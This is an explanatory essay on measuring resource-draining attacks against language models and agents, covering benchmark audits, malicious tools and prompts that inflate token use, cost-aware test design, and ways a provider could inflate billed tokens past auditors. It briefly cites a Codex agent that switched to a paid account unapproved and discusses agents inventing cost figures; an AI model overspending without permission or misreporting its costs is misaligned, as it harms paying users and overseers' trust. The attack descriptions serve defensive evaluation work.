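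Published research has mostly used the same kinds of score. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate and 21 a harm score. Other metrics measured the variety of the attacks or the quality of the text, but none on the review's list counted tokens, money or time. Six papers reported the average number of attempts, which measures the attacker's effort rather than the victim's bill. The review covers papers found by June 2025, mainly from conferences on AI, language and human-computer interaction. It largely leaves out security conferences, such as the one where Li and colleagues presented ThinkTrap, so it can't show that nobody measures tokens, money or time.

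### The coverage audit

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and two colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks checked which kinds of attack the standard benchmarks test. They took 932 papers from 2023 to 2026 and had a language model extract every named attack on a deployed model. After merging duplicates, they had 2,521 attacks, which they sorted into 507 types. Those types include 106 that they added for attacks that seemed possible but didn't appear in the papers.

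They then placed the types in a grid with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the defence the attack gets around. The numbers below are attack types. The letters show which cells HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) cover.

| Attacker's target | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and audio | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
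| Harmful output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers two of its four cells only partly, and the total is 4 without them. Iyer and colleagues also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no new cells. None of the six benchmarks covers any cell in the service-disruption row.

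The 25% figure depends on how the researchers drew the grid. The benchmarks cover 25% of the cells but about 80% of the attack types, because 409 of the 507 types fall in covered cells. The empty bottom row is a more robust finding, since it stays empty however the columns are divided. That row also includes attacks that aren't about cost, such as tricks that make a model refuse harmless requests or distract it into wrong answers.

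The audit lists several published attacks that the benchmarks wouldn't detect. In its original experiments, OverThink made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct, compared with 3.4 times as many in Miao and colleagues' later test. Another attack targets routers, programs that save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A specially chosen prefix made open-source routers send the expensive model 88% to 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the cheap one. On OpenRouter, a commercial service, the attack raised costs up to eightfold. Because it raises the price of each token, even a test that counted tokens could miss it.

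### What the audit leaves open

All six benchmarks are public and date from 2023 and 2024. The paper acknowledges that private tests may cover more of the grid. Further tests could only fill more cells, so the result is an upper bound on the gap for the industry as a whole, though Iyer and colleagues call it a lower bound.

The papers all come from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems and doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. The researchers compared the database with an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant papers. They say the techniques in the other 18 still appear in their grid, because papers in the database cite them. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test stealing information through planted text, but the grid has a zero for it, so a zero doesn't mean that no such attack exists.

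These problems affect the numbers in the grid more than the letters, because the researchers decided what each benchmark covers by reading its documentation. They also made some mistakes about coverage. They write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. They also write that none of the six benchmarks checks whether the agent gave a correct answer under attack, although AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the user's task.

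A more important omission is BenchOverflow, a 2026 benchmark for models that write far too much in response to plain requests. Iyer and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks work, but don't count it as a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' DoW-Bench measures the same kind of harm in agents. Researchers have therefore built tests specifically for resource-draining harm, but the six standard benchmarks leave it out.

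The audit doesn't cover the system cards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish with their models, or evaluations by government institutes, so it doesn't show whether those organizations check for this harm. The first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, came out in December 2024 and has no category for it. Its 12 hazard categories, such as hate, defamation and weapons, all concern what a reply says.

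Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing program, records the tokens used in each run and can stop a run that exceeds a limit on tokens or time. But using ten times as many tokens as necessary doesn't make a model fail a safety test unless the tester adds a rule against it.

### Security lists name the harm

Security specialists traditionally protect the secrecy of information, its accuracy, and the availability of the systems that hold it. An attack that ties up a machine therefore counts as a security problem even if it steals or corrupts nothing. The audit's grid has a row for service disruption because its rows come from STRIDE, a general checklist of software threats that includes denial of service.

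Catalogues of attacks on AI follow the same tradition. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists "cost harvesting", in which an attacker sends useless or expensive queries to raise the victim's costs, and gives sponge examples as one method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes energy-latency attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy also describes an attack similar to OverThink, in which planted text makes a model do a time-consuming task before answering.

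The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth in the August edition (OWASP, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the term means that an application allows excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, so attackers can disrupt the service, run up unsustainable costs or copy the model. This category is broader than resource-draining harm because it includes copying a model, which is theft.

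For the first time, the ranking also used data on real incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest.

According to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, practitioners' votes moved unbounded consumption up the list as its costs became visible on invoices. More frequent incidents don't seem to be the reason. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the new entry puts less emphasis on denial of service and more on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can spend very little and make the victim spend a lot. The first edition, in 2023, ranked "model denial of service" fourth, so the risk fell six places before it rose four.

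The incident records may also undercount these losses. A software flaw gets an entry in a vulnerability database, but a company that pays an unexpectedly high bill has little reason to report it anywhere. Incident data can understate other risks too. Prompt injection, where an attacker's text changes a model's behaviour, came first in OWASP's overall ranking but would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks become public.

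Lists like these can remind a developer to set a spending cap, but they don't help anyone choose between two models, because they rank kinds of risk and don't measure how a particular model behaves.

### Leaderboards that count cost

Some public leaderboards do measure what models cost to run. ARC Prize, which tests models on visual puzzles, publishes the cost per task beside each score, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports the cost of running each agent. Measuring cost is therefore not technically difficult. But these leaderboards test ability on ordinary tasks, with no malicious tools or planted text. A model that completes all of those tasks cheaply could still generate 80,000 tokens of numbers when a malicious tool server requests them.

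An average can also hide rare, extreme costs. If one task in 1,000 costs 315 times as much as usual, the average cost rises by only 31%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary difference between two models.

### Testing the explanations

One explanation is that AI developers came to define safety as the absence of harmful content. Mazeika and colleagues based HarmBench on the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and chose behaviours that break laws or widely shared norms. Of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, 53 took their list of risks from an earlier source and only 4 proposed a new one, so most later studies would have repeated any omissions in the early lists. But this can't be the whole explanation, because InjecAgent and AgentDojo test actions instead of text and still don't measure how much money, compute or time an agent uses.

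Single-turn testing only partly explains why safety evaluations miss these harms. HarmBench's text tests stop after one reply, so they can't detect a tool that keeps an agent busy over several calls. But the Chatter Attack needs only one reply, and it raised a small DeepSeek model's average reply length from 424 tokens to 13,346. Under HarmBench's 512-token limit, the increase would have looked like about 20%. A single-turn test could catch this attack if it had a higher limit and counted tokens. AgentDojo allows many turns but would miss the attack because its scores don't include a token count.

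Benchmark designers can reasonably object that cost depends on the deployment. Tool attacks multiplied output by up to 658 in a simulator but by at most 15.6 in OpenClaw, where agents could write scripts. Prices and caching also affect the bill, so a single cost score could mislead.

But judgements of harmful content also vary with the test. Wan and colleagues applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under one evaluator and Llama-3 under another, while the human labels showed little difference. Researchers still publish such scores and fix some settings to make them comparable, as Mazeika and colleagues did with reply length. To compare resource use, they could also fix the host and the tools, and count tokens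 and calls instead of dollars.

The remaining explanation is that nobody is clearly responsible. One company trains the model, another may write the host and a third may run the tool server, while the customer who pays may have built none of them. A model developer could leave limits to the customer, just as MCP's maintainers left them to the host.

This is plausible, but prompt injection involves the same companies, and researchers have built benchmarks for it. The difference may be that prompt injection can lead to stolen data, which nearly everyone considers serious, while fewer people see a large bill as a safety failure. I suspect this matters more than any technical obstacle.

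### Is this a safety problem?

There is a good case for leaving cost to the security and operations teams that already look after computer systems. A spending cap limits the loss, and a company can often recover some of the money. AWS cut the DN42 bill by more than two thirds, for example, whereas nobody can take back weapon instructions once a model has given them out. The remedies are also familiar. Mend.io points out that application security has had rate and spending limits for twenty years. Larry Maccherone, a software founder quoted by ReversingLabs, expects security for agents to resemble site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.

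Safety teams also have limited time, and most people would want them to spend it on weapons and cyberattacks before excessive token use. A badly designed cost score could also lead developers to cut reasoning that improves answers.

The argument that lost money can be recovered is weaker when an attack makes a service unavailable, whether by using up a company's allowance or by slowing a shared server, as ThinkTrap did. A refund wouldn't give other users their time back or undo a robot's 40-second delay in responding.

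Operations teams also rely on signs that something has gone wrong, and a run that returns the right answer may show none. The safety judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests missed nearly all the attacked sessions, and an increase as small as LeechHijack's may go unnoticed on a bill.

Customers can cap the damage, but only the developer can train a model to be less compliant with malicious tools. Customers also can't choose the more resistant models if nobody publishes the test results.

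Some expensive accidents also involve behaviour that safety teams already worry about. The Codex agent that switched to a paid account cost its user only a few hundred dollars that day, but an agent that assumes it may use any access key it finds could do much worse than overspend.

Routine waste, such as long answers to easy questions, still seems to be a matter for operations teams. The case for safety testing is much stronger when someone tries to make a model waste resources, because the outcome then depends partly on how the model responds to manipulation, as with prompt injection. These tests needn't take much time away from more serious risks, because testers who already run AgentDojo have the records they need to count tokens and tool calls.

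## What would a cost-aware check involve?

A cost-aware check runs an agent on the same tasks with and without something that might waste resources, such as a malicious tool. It then compares what the runs cost as well as whether they succeeded. Alongside their audit, Iyer and colleagues set out what a test for resource-draining harm would need:

- a record of tokens, time and money for each request, alongside whether the answer was right
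- a stated budget for the attacker, such as a number of requests per minute, and a stated capacity for the defender
- scenarios that cover exhausted computing power, degraded answers and denial of wallet

A result means little unless it is reported with the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity. ThinkTrap's five requests a minute, for example, were a heavy load only because the server was small. For a tool attack, the budget includes which tools the attacker controls, how much text each can return and how many trial runs the attacker gets to improve the wording. The defender's capacity includes the host's limits, such as the six-call limit in Zhou and colleagues' simulator.

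Iyer and colleagues wrote a fuller specification for one part of their grid, direct instructions that disrupt a service. It covers 37 distinct attacks of 13 types, drawn from 25 papers. One of these, CatAttack, adds irrelevant text to a question. It tripled error rates and pushed 42% of queries past 1.5 times their token budget. The specification calls for measuring the increases in tokens and response time, the cost in money, the correctness of the answers, and how much work the server still completes under attack.

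This plan is assembled from published results, and the researchers didn't run it. It doesn't include a count of calls to the model, a baseline for the increases or a number of repetitions. It also leaves out malicious tools, which belong to another part of the grid.

### BenchOverflow

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) is already a working benchmark for chatbots without tools. It measures how much models write in response to plain requests that invite very long replies. It uses nine kinds of request, such as asking for a huge number of items, an endless story, the full text of an old book or every step of a long calculation. None of the prompts contains gibberish or instructions to ignore the model's rules.

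GPT-4o wrote more than 300 prompts of each kind from human-written descriptions and examples. The researchers tested 100 of each, along with 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection of conversations. They ran every prompt four times on nine models, for a total of 36,000 replies, and cut each reply off at 5,000 tokens. They recorded the average length and the share of replies that passed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens.

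All nine models wrote longer replies to these prompts than to the ordinary ones. Replies reached the limit most often when the prompt demanded a specific, very large amount of text or asked for text that takes many tokens to write, such as long numbers spelled out in words.

Refusing a request didn't always save tokens. When a prompt asked for every member of an enormous category, the models refused 45% to 93% of the time, and these refusals were often short. When a prompt named an extreme length, refusal rates ranged from 10% for GPT-5 to 82% for Qwen-3-4B, but both models wrote close to 5,000 tokens in some of the replies that counted as refusals. They explained at length why they wouldn't do the task, or did part of it anyway. A safety test that counts refusals as passes would miss this token use. But the language model that judged the replies also counted partial answers as refusals,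 so some of these replies may have been unfinished attempts.

Feiglin and colleagues measure how well a model controls the length of its replies, which isn't quite the same as measuring waste. A user who asks for 1,200 trivia questions presumably wants a long reply. The ordinary prompts are also requests for different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task's size.

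The 5,000-token limit also affects the models unequally. On ordinary prompts, GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens and Claude Sonnet averaged 310, so GPT-5's average could rise by a factor of at most 2.6 and Claude Sonnet's by a factor of up to 16. All nine models are now old, and the benchmark doesn't cover agents.

### Running the same task both ways

A tester can separate waste from necessary work by pairing the runs. The tester runs each task several times normally and several times with the disturbance, and keeps everything else the same, including the model version, the host, the effort setting and the limits. For each task, the extra cost is

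*d* = (average cost with the disturbance) − (average cost without it)

Pairing matters because token use varies so much between tasks. If one task normally takes 2,000 tokens and another takes 200,000, a disturbance that adds 5,000 could easily go unnoticed in a comparison between the two.

The order of the runs can distort the result too, because a later run may read text that an earlier one cached. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of budget, the fixed-budget runs read 14.7% of their input from the cache when they went first and 42.7% when they went second. A tester should therefore vary the order and report cached and new input separately.

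The check also needs to record its settings. The surviving records of the 243 main runs in Zhang and colleagues' DoW-Bench include the models' names and token counts but not the temperature, turn limit, caching policy or price-list version. Other researchers would have to guess the missing settings to repeat the experiment.

The results should keep success, tokens, calls, time and money apart, because a combined score can hide a loss. Dong, Lu and colleagues combined several measurements into a score for how hard an attack is to notice:

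score = *c* / (1 + Σ *w*ₖΔₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each Δₖ is the relative increase in one visible sign of trouble: model calls, tool calls, repeated attempts or time. The weight *w*ₖ, from 0 to 1, measures how clearly the interface displays that sign. The score is reasonable for its purpose, but it is zero for any session that never returns the right answer, whether that session was the most expensive or cost almost nothing. The researchers therefore report token use separately.

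A tester should calculate the cost in money last. Prices change often, so the tester can publish the token counts and apply a dated price list to them. Anyone can then recalculate the cost with current prices.

### What each factor divides by

Three of the best-known figures for attacks on agents (658, 14,293 and 16.4) each use a different baseline, so they are not measurements of the same thing.

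| Factor | Study | Cost under attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 658 | Zhou and colleagues | 57,255 output tokens per request | 87 output tokens for the same requests with untouched tools |
| 14,293 | Zhang and colleagues | All the input tokens in one session | The input tokens in that session's first call |
| 16.4 | Dong, Lu and colleagues | 218,697 input tokens per session | 13,337 input tokens in a typical ordinary session |

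The choice of baseline can change the result several times over, even for a single session. The three-call task in the earlier price example cost 43.5 cents. If a malicious tool stretches it to 12 calls, and each prompt is still 2,000 tokens longer than the last, the session uses 252,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens and costs $2.82.

| Comparison | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Output, against the ordinary session | 6,000 / 1,500 | 4 |
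| Money, against the ordinary session | $2.82 / $0.435 | 6.5 |
| Input, against the ordinary session | 252,000 / 36,000 | 7 |
| Input, against its own first call | 252,000 / 10,000 | 25.2 |

All four figures are correct. The last one makes the attack look the worst, but the ordinary session already scores 3.6 on that measure.

The published studies contain enough data to try other baselines. On Mistral Large, the model behind the figure of 14,293, the median direct attack scored 4,337 on the same measure and the median ordinary session scored 23.7. That is a ratio of 183, though the tasks still differed. Dong, Lu and colleagues also compared one attacked Gemini session with a matching ordinary session and got a factor of 8.9 instead of 16.4. One pair of sessions can't replace a median, but the difference is large enough to matter.

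The most useful baseline for a safety test is the same task run on the same host without the disturbance. A tester should report the factor together with the baseline in tokens and the difference in cost between the two runs. In the invented session, that difference is $2.39, which the customer loses.

### Finding the rare expensive runs

A typical run can look fine even when a few others use far more tokens. Suppose 100 runs of a task normally use 4,000 tokens each. With the disturbance, 97 use 4,400 tokens each and three use 200,000 each.

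| Statistic | Normal | With disturbance | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4,000 | 4,400 | 1.1 |
| 95th percentile | 4,000 | 4,400 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 4,000 | 10,268 | 2.6 |
| Mean of the most expensive 5% | 4,000 | 121,760 | 30 |
| Maximum | 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 |

The median and the 95th percentile each rise by only 10%, so reporting just one of them would not reveal the three runs that account for 94% of the extra tokens. The mean reflects those runs, but a moderate increase in every run could produce the same mean. A tester should therefore also publish the maximum and the mean of the runs that used the most tokens.

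The tester also has to do enough runs to see the problem at all. If a fraction *p* of runs go badly wrong, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run has a 3% chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 11% in four runs, 46% in 20 and 95% in 100. When none of *n* runs goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues saw no false alarms in 210 ordinary tasks and used this rule to conclude that the false-alarm rate could be up to 1.4%.

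A problem that affects a small share of sessions can be costly at scale. If 3% of a company's 10,000 daily sessions each used 196,000 extra output tokens, the company would pay about $2,350 more a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's price.

Any cap on the test runs changes these statistics. If the host stopped every run at 50,000 tokens, the mean in the example would fall from 10,268 to 5,768 and the factor from 2.6 to 1.4, even though the agent would be no better at resisting the disturbance. The tester should set the cap well above normal use and report how many runs reached it. The tester can then do a second set of runs with the customer's real limits to measure the loss that remains in practice.

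### Five behaviours to test

A tester can set up situations that each call for a particular kind of restraint, because the total money, compute and time an agent uses isn't enough to identify what it did wrong.

| Behaviour | Situation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when a tool keeps failing | A tool returns the same error every time | Calls and tokens used after the third identical error |
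| Noticing a lack of progress | A tool keeps returning new text that adds nothing to the task | Tokens used between the last useful step and the end |
| Respecting a stated budget | The instructions set a limit, which is sometimes too low for the task | How often and how far the agent exceeds it |
| Asking before large spending | A paid service is within reach, and the user hasn't approved its use | Money spent before the agent asks |
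| Reporting cost truthfully | The user asks afterwards what the job cost | The difference between the agent's figure and the log |

An agent that always stops early or asks permission for everything would do well in most of these situations but be nearly useless. Each situation therefore needs a counterpart in which continuing is the right choice. For example, a tool could fail twice and then work, as real services often do. A slow search could turn up one useful fact at each step. Or the user could approve the spending in advance, so that asking for permission only wastes time.

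The spending test can recreate the case of the Codex agent that switched to a paid account, using a simulated service that displays prices and records charges but takes no money. The log has to cover requests from the host, from programs that the agent writes, and from child tasks that it starts.

Truthful reporting is harder to score because an agent may have no access to its own bill. In that case, the tester should accept "I don't know" as an honest answer and count an invented figure as a failure. If the host gives the agent a running total, the agent's report should match it.

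Much of the tooling for these tests already exists. Inspect counts tokens and can limit them, and DoW-Bench records input tokens, output tokens and tool calls at every turn. A tester would still need to add the disturbances, the paired comparison and a rule for what counts as a failure.

### Can agents keep to a budget?

Researchers have studied budgets more than the other four behaviours. An agent can't plan within a budget if it doesn't know how much is left, so *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a small module called Budget Tracker to the agent's loop. At each step, the module lists how many times the agent has used each tool and how many uses remain. At the first step, it also gives brief advice on how to use tools when the budget is large or small.

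Telling agents how much they have spent doesn't seem to be enough to keep them within budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gave agents a set of tools with different prices per call and a hard budget for each task. Strong models often exceeded the budget even when they received a spending update after every call. The main causes were repeated retries and unproductive exploration, the behaviours in the first two rows of the table above. A budget test can therefore also catch those problems, although it can't tell them apart without a log of the calls.

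A tester can also check whether an agent can work out its remaining budget. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a model has $10,000 to answer 500 questions and must decide for each one whether to pay for a web search. One version of the prompt states how many searches the model can still afford. The other gives only the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, so the model has to calculate

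remaining searches = (10,000 − price × searches made) / price

rounded down. At $100 a search, a model that has made 40 searches can afford 60 more. The researchers vary the price from nothing to $10,000. Up to $20, the budget covers a search for every question. Above that, the model has to save its searches for the questions that need them most. If a model does well only when the prompt states the remaining number, the problem is its arithmetic and not its willingness to economize.

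*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026) goes further by requiring the agent to declare, before each step, how many tokens it will use, and then to keep to that number. After the step, the agent is told how many tokens it used and how many remain. Comparing the declared and actual numbers would give a tester a simple measure of how well an agent predicts its own token use.

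However, that budget covers only the tokens the agent writes, not the task description or the tool results. A malicious tool could therefore run up a large input bill while the agent stayed within its budget. A cost-aware check should budget for input as well, preferably in money.

### When spending more is the right choice

Hard tasks justify more computing than easy ones, so a score based only on low cost would reward an agent for giving up. Requiring a minimum success rate helps, but cheaper, worse answers can still look like an improvement.

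In BenchOverflow, Feiglin and colleagues extended the ordinary prompts with a sentence that asked for a concise and precise reply. A language model then judged whether each reply answered the request fully, partly or not at all. The table gives the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, with reminder | Full answers, normal | Full answers, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
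| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 | 70 | 78.2% | 32.8% |

GPT-5 used 29% fewer tokens with no apparent loss, which suggests that the extra tokens had been wasted. Gemini used 92% fewer, but many of its full answers became partial.

Dividing the cost by the number of successes doesn't solve this. Gemini used 694 tokens per full answer normally and only 93 with the reminder, so it looks about seven times as efficient while giving far fewer full answers. A better measure takes account of what an answer is worth. If a full answer is worth *V* more than a partial one, the net value of a run is

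*V* × (share of full answers) − average cost

At $40 per million output tokens, the 596 tokens that Gemini saved would be worth about 2.4 cents, but its share of full answers fell by 38.4 percentage points. The reminder would pay for itself only if *V* were less than about 6 cents. *V* could be that low for casual questions, but hardly for professional work. A tester can't choose *V* for every customer, so the published results should give both success and cost so that customers can apply their own value.

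The cost figures should also include every attacked run, whether or not it succeeded.

Another way to avoid rewarding low spending is to fix the budget and test how well a model divides it. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives models six problems at once with a single budget, so a model that spends too long on one problem has less left for the others. Each set contains three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order and without labels. The benchmark has 50 sets each for mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning.

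The researchers set each model's budget at 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit, so that naturally wordy models wouldn't be restricted more than terse ones. In one version, the budget is a number of output tokens. In the other, the model works as an agent with a limited number of actions, and the host displays how many remain and blocks any beyond the limit.

The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each. From these results they calculated the best way to divide the budget in hindsight, and compared it with what the model achieved:

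gap = (best score − actual score) / best score

If the best division would have solved four problems and the model solved three, the gap is 25%. Across six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best division did better than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and equally well in the other.

With the tight budget, models most often missed solvable problems because they had spent it all on others. With the looser budget, they more often stopped after partial progress. A test that only penalized overspending would miss the second kind of failure. General ability didn't predict the results well. Models within two points of each other on a combined score from more than 50 benchmarks had gaps that differed by up to 60.6 percentage points.

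The gap probably overstates how badly the models did. No real agent knows in advance how much of the budget each problem needs, and with only five runs per level, luck can affect which division looks best. The researchers found that an equal split of the budget would have beaten three of the six models in one setting. But that comparison counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget, which is easier than solving it in one attempt. The differences between models are more informative than the size of any one gap.

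### Can a tester trust the token count?

A tester who runs an open model can count its tokens directly. With most commercial models, the tester has only the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens.

A provider could abuse this. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes token inflation, where the provider bills for extra reasoning, from call inflation, where a service that runs agents for its customers bills for extra calls. A tester who controls the host can log the calls independently, so token inflation is the main remaining problem.

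Researchers have proposed several ways to audit the reported number:

- *CoIn* (2025) has the provider submit digital fingerprints of its reasoning to an independent auditor. The auditor checks how many blocks of text there are and whether a sample of them is relevant to the answer. In the original tests, it detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.
- PALACE, from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), estimates how much reasoning a question and its answer should have needed. A reported count far from the estimate is suspicious.
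- A third method looks for statistical irregularities across many reported counts when the reasoning text is visible.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could evade all three. CoIn checks whether the reasoning is relevant, but a provider can submit relevant text that the model never generated. The researchers repeated the genuine reasoning several times, which raised the token count by 1,469% on average without detection. An increase of that size would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569.

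An auditor could reject exact duplicates. The researchers got around this check by adding a few tokens to each copy, which changed its fingerprint but hardly affected its meaning. The strongest version of this attack still inflated the count by 985%.

PALACE has a different weakness, because the auditor bases its estimate on an answer that the provider writes. Rewriting answers in a longer style raised the estimate by 30% on average, and adding the word "boxed" at the end raised it by 82 tokens. The provider also supplies the auditor's training data. The researchers achieved inflation of up to 247% by tampering with both the answers and the training data.

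FragToken showed that the same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens, so seeing the reasoning isn't enough to verify the token count. The researchers overstated some counts and understated others, inflating the total by 51% without triggering the statistical test.

These experiments show what a provider could do but give no evidence that any company has done it. Counts can also be wrong for innocent reasons. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude two of eight sessions from a token comparison because the input counts from an intermediary service contained unexplained jumps.

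Hoque and colleagues conclude that reliable auditing needs evidence the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware could sign a record of the computation, a cryptographic proof could confirm that the model ran, or an independent party could repeat the run. Repeating it would require access to the model, which most leading companies don't offer.

Testers can run a cost-aware check without waiting for this. If a provider overstated every token count by the same percentage, the error would cancel out when the tester divided the cost under attack by the normal cost. It would not cancel out if the provider inflated the counts for long replies more than for short ones, or inflated only some customers' bills. Response times give a rough independent check, since a model that actually writes ten times as many tokens should usually take much longer, although busy servers also cause delays.

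How much this uncertainty matters depends on the purpose of the test. A customer estimating how much money an attack could cost can use the billed amount, because they would pay it whether or not the tokens were real. A researcher comparing how easily two models waste computing power needs the true token counts. For now, that comparison is more reliable for open models than for commercial ones.
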